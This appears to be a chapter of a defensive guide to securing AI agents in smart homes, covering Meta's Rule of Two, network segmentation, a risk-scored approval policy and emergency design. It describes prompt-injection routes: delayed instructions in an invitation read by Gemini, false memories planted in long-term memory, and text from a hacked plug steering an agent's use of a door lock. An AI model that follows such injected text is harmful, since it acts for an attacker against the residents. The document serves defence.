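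Tracking works badly for requests that depend on what the outside text says. If a resident asks the agent to follow the repair steps in an error message, the software can't write the whole program before it reads the message. To catch delayed instructions like those in the first attack on Gemini, a tracking system has to keep its labels on old text. Someone must also write the rules for every home, and a rule that marks the wrong source as trusted will let an attack through without any sign of trouble.

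### Meta's Rule of Two

Few residents could install a tracking system, but Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simple enough to apply by hand. It lists three properties of an agent:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of three abilities in a single session (one continuous context): processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Gemini had all three when it read a stranger's invitation in a conversation where it could also open the windows of someone's home.

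A household could split the work among three agents, each of which lacks one property:

| Agent | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive systems or data | Can change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the web and switches lamps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads cameras and logs, and reports only to the resident | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs the heating from typed requests and checked numbers | No | Yes | Yes |

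The third agent is the hardest to get right. Meta's example of trustworthy input is email from close friends, but home devices may have flaws that nobody will fix. Readings from such a device count as untrustworthy unless ordinary code has reduced them to numbers or a fixed set of states, which may be false but can't carry instructions.

Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the chain of attack. For example, an agent could lose its device controls as soon as it reads a camera picture and get them back only in a new session. This safeguard would fail if the agent kept text between sessions in long-term memory, where the second Gemini attack planted false information.

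Meta published the rule as guidance, without test results. It acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

### Two networks and one agent

*Network segmentation* divides a home's network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. A resident might put the television box and the cheap plugs on one part and the hub, computers and phones on another. An infected box could then not contact the hub or the connector directly. This would have blocked the home-network route for exploiting several of the flaws that Home Assistant and ha-mcp disclosed in 2026.

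Segmentation requires the router to block traffic between the networks. Home Assistant's advisory on the March flaw listed guest networks as one way in, so a second Wi-Fi name doesn't guarantee this separation. Segmentation also doesn't protect data in the vendor's cloud. A camera on its own network still sends pictures to its maker, where a flaw like Meari's exposes them.

An agent can undo the separation between parts of a home network without breaking any of the router's rules. The hub has to connect to the cheap plugs' part of the network to control them. It passes their names and states to the agent, which also has tools for the front-door lock on the other part. Text from a hacked plug can therefore influence how the agent uses the lock, while the router records only permitted traffic between the hub and its devices. To keep the benefit of separation, a resident would need to give the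 agent tools for only one part, or make sure that only numbers and fixed states pass between the parts.

There appear to be no published tests of how much network segmentation protects a home with an agent. Segmentation also takes some skill to set up, and phones may stop finding speakers and televisions on a different part of the network.

### A policy for five devices

All these safeguards depend on someone deciding which actions are dangerous. Fernandes and colleagues point out that commands for the same device can carry very different risks. Turning an oven on at the wrong time can start a fire, while turning it off may only leave food uncooked. They suggest grouping commands by risk, so a policy should assign risk levels to actions rather than devices.

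A simple version adds three scores:

Total = harm (0 to 2) + difficulty of undoing the result (0 to 2) + 1 if the device no longer gets security updates

The agent may act freely if the total is 0 or 1. It must ask if the total is 2 or 3, and it gets no tool for the action if the total is 4 or 5.

| Action | Harm | Difficulty of undoing | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a lamp on or off | 0 | 0 | 0: allow | 1: allow |
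| Change a thermostat within fixed limits | 1 | 0 | 1: allow | 2: ask |
| Lock the front door | 1 | 0 | 1: allow | 2: ask |
| Switch on the boiler | 1 | 1 | 2: ask | 3: ask |
| Look through the front-door camera | 1 | 2 | 3: ask | 4: never |
| Unlock the front door | 2 | 2 | 4: never | 5: never |

The scores are judgements, and a household could reasonably choose others. The camera scores 2 for undoing because nobody can take back a picture once it has left the home. A camera in a bedroom would also score 2 for harm, which would make it "never" even with updates. The boiler scores 1 for undoing because it can waste hours of fuel before anyone notices. Switching it off in a hard frost could burst the pipes, so the score for one action can change with the season.

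Mesa-core's default settings are similar to the table's for lamps and locks but stricter for the thermostat, which always needs approval. The table allows small thermostat changes without approval because fixed limits on temperature and running time keep the harm small. Without those limits, the thermostat should move to "ask".

"Never" applies to the agent, not to the resident, who can still use a key, a keypad or the lock's own app.

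### When a device loses support

The thermostat's score rises when its maker stops issuing updates, even though it still works as before, because any flaw found later will probably go unfixed. Residents often can't find out when support ends, so the cautious choice is to treat an unknown date as no support. The extra point for an unsupported device is only a rough allowance, since even a supported device may have publicly known flaws that its maker never fixed.

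Suppose that an unsupported device has a 1% chance of compromise each year. Over five years without updates, the chance is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

The yearly figure is an assumption. It will probably rise as attackers find more flaws, which would make the five-year figure too low.

A higher score limits what the agent does to a device, but it doesn't stop an attacker from hacking the device directly. If the manufacturer no longer supports the front-door lock, removing the agent's access still leaves a weak lock on the door, so replacing the lock is better. Until then, having the agent ask before it locks the door has one practical use, which is to remind someone to check the bolt in case the lock reports "locked" when it isn't.

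The agent also relies on devices for data. A new lock with regular updates could still open for a burglar if the decision to open it depends on an old sensor. The policy therefore needs a second rule that gives an action the extra point if any device that influenced it lacks updates, even if the device the agent operates is up to date.

Some households will override the "never" so that the door unlocks when someone comes home. Suppose the trigger is an arrival sensor by the gate that lost support five years ago. On the assumption above, there is a 5% chance that an attacker can fake an arrival, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Faking an event takes little effort when the receiving software can't check where it came from, as the fake carbon monoxide alarm on SmartThings shows.

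Requiring a second, independent sensor to agree would reduce the chance to about 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). But two sensors that share a maker or a vendor cloud may fail together, which could leave the chance close to 5%. A person's approval on a supported phone is a better second source, because an attacker would have to deceive the person or compromise a different kind of device. The old sensor can still trigger the approval request or turn on the porch light.

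### Too many questions

People who see a question many times a day tend to stop reading it, and the best remedy is for the agent to ask rarely. Meta recognises this risk, though there appear to be no published measurements of it for home agents.

An agent might carry out 20 commands a day: 14 for lamps, four for the thermostat, one for the boiler and one for the camera. If it asked the resident about every command, it would ask 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. Under the policy above, it would ask only about the boiler and the camera, or twice a day. If the thermostat then lost support, it would ask six times a day.

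Six approval requests a day may be enough to make even a careful resident approve them without much thought. Replacing the old thermostat would bring the number back to two. Another option is to let the agent change the old thermostat by one degree at a time without asking, as long as the code also limits the total change per day.

### Losing convenience

Restrictions also block harmless uses. When SmartThings shortened the life of its tokens, one user on its forum described using a token that could only run preset scenes to adjust the lights when the television started or stopped. Having to get a new token every day would have made the setup pointless. Another user suggested 28 days as a compromise. Their complaint was fair, because the new limit treated a token for a few lights like a token for a whole home. A limit based on what each token can do would have caused less trouble.

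Many conveniences don't need an agent. A fixed rule can lock the door at 11 pm or warm the bathroom before breakfast, and text in a device's name can't change what the rule does. The agent can help a resident write the rule, and the resident can check it once before switching it on. The agent is then needed only for requests that rules handle badly, such as "make it cosy in here", and most of those involve lamps and small changes in temperature.

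### Residents who depend on automation

If an agent is banned from unlocking the front door, a resident who can't reach it may have no other way to let in a carer. None of the safeguards described here appears to have published tests with disabled or older residents, so the policy should allow exceptions for what a resident needs, and other protections should compensate for the added risk.

The resident could open the door without involving the model. Home Assistant's built-in assistant can carry out a fixed spoken command, although anyone within earshot could say it too. A button by the bed is safer because someone has to be in the room to press it. Releasebot's notes for December describe new triggers that distinguish a double press from a long hold on remotes and wall switches. Requiring a long hold would make it less likely that someone unlocks the door by accident.

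If the resident needs the agent to unlock the door, the action can move from "never" to "ask". The lock should then be a supported model, and the code could allow unlocking only during the carer's usual visiting hours. *AC4A* notes that someone other than the user, such as a company supervisor, can grant an agent's permissions. In a home, a relative or the carer could approve the request, but only if the resident agrees, because that person would also gain control over who comes in.

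### When refusing does the harm

The hardest objection to answer is that an agent that waits for approval is useless in an emergency if the only person at home is unconscious. But in the PromptShield Home tests, none of the model set-ups raised the alarm for a real fall. Models also did badly on Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's failure tests, some of which concerned life safety. The response to an emergency therefore shouldn't depend only on a current model's decision to act or hold back.

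Emergency actions also differ in risk. Sounding a siren, turning on the lights and calling a relative do little harm if the alarm is false. Ordinary code can do all three when a single smoke detector goes off, even an old one, without asking the agent or the resident. Unlocking the front door is riskier because a burglar could fake the alarm, so it should require confirmation from a second, independent detector or from a person outside the home who can check by phone. This may delay rescuers, and a household where nobody could get to the door might decide that the delay is more dangerous than the burglar.

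The designer must also decide what happens when nobody answers a question. Mesa-core blocks whatever it can't verify, which is the right default for a lock but would be the wrong one for heating if the resident had collapsed in January and the bedroom was at 9 °C. The heating needs a minimum temperature as well as a maximum, and the heater should use its own sensor to maintain that minimum even if the agent, the hub and the resident all fail to respond.
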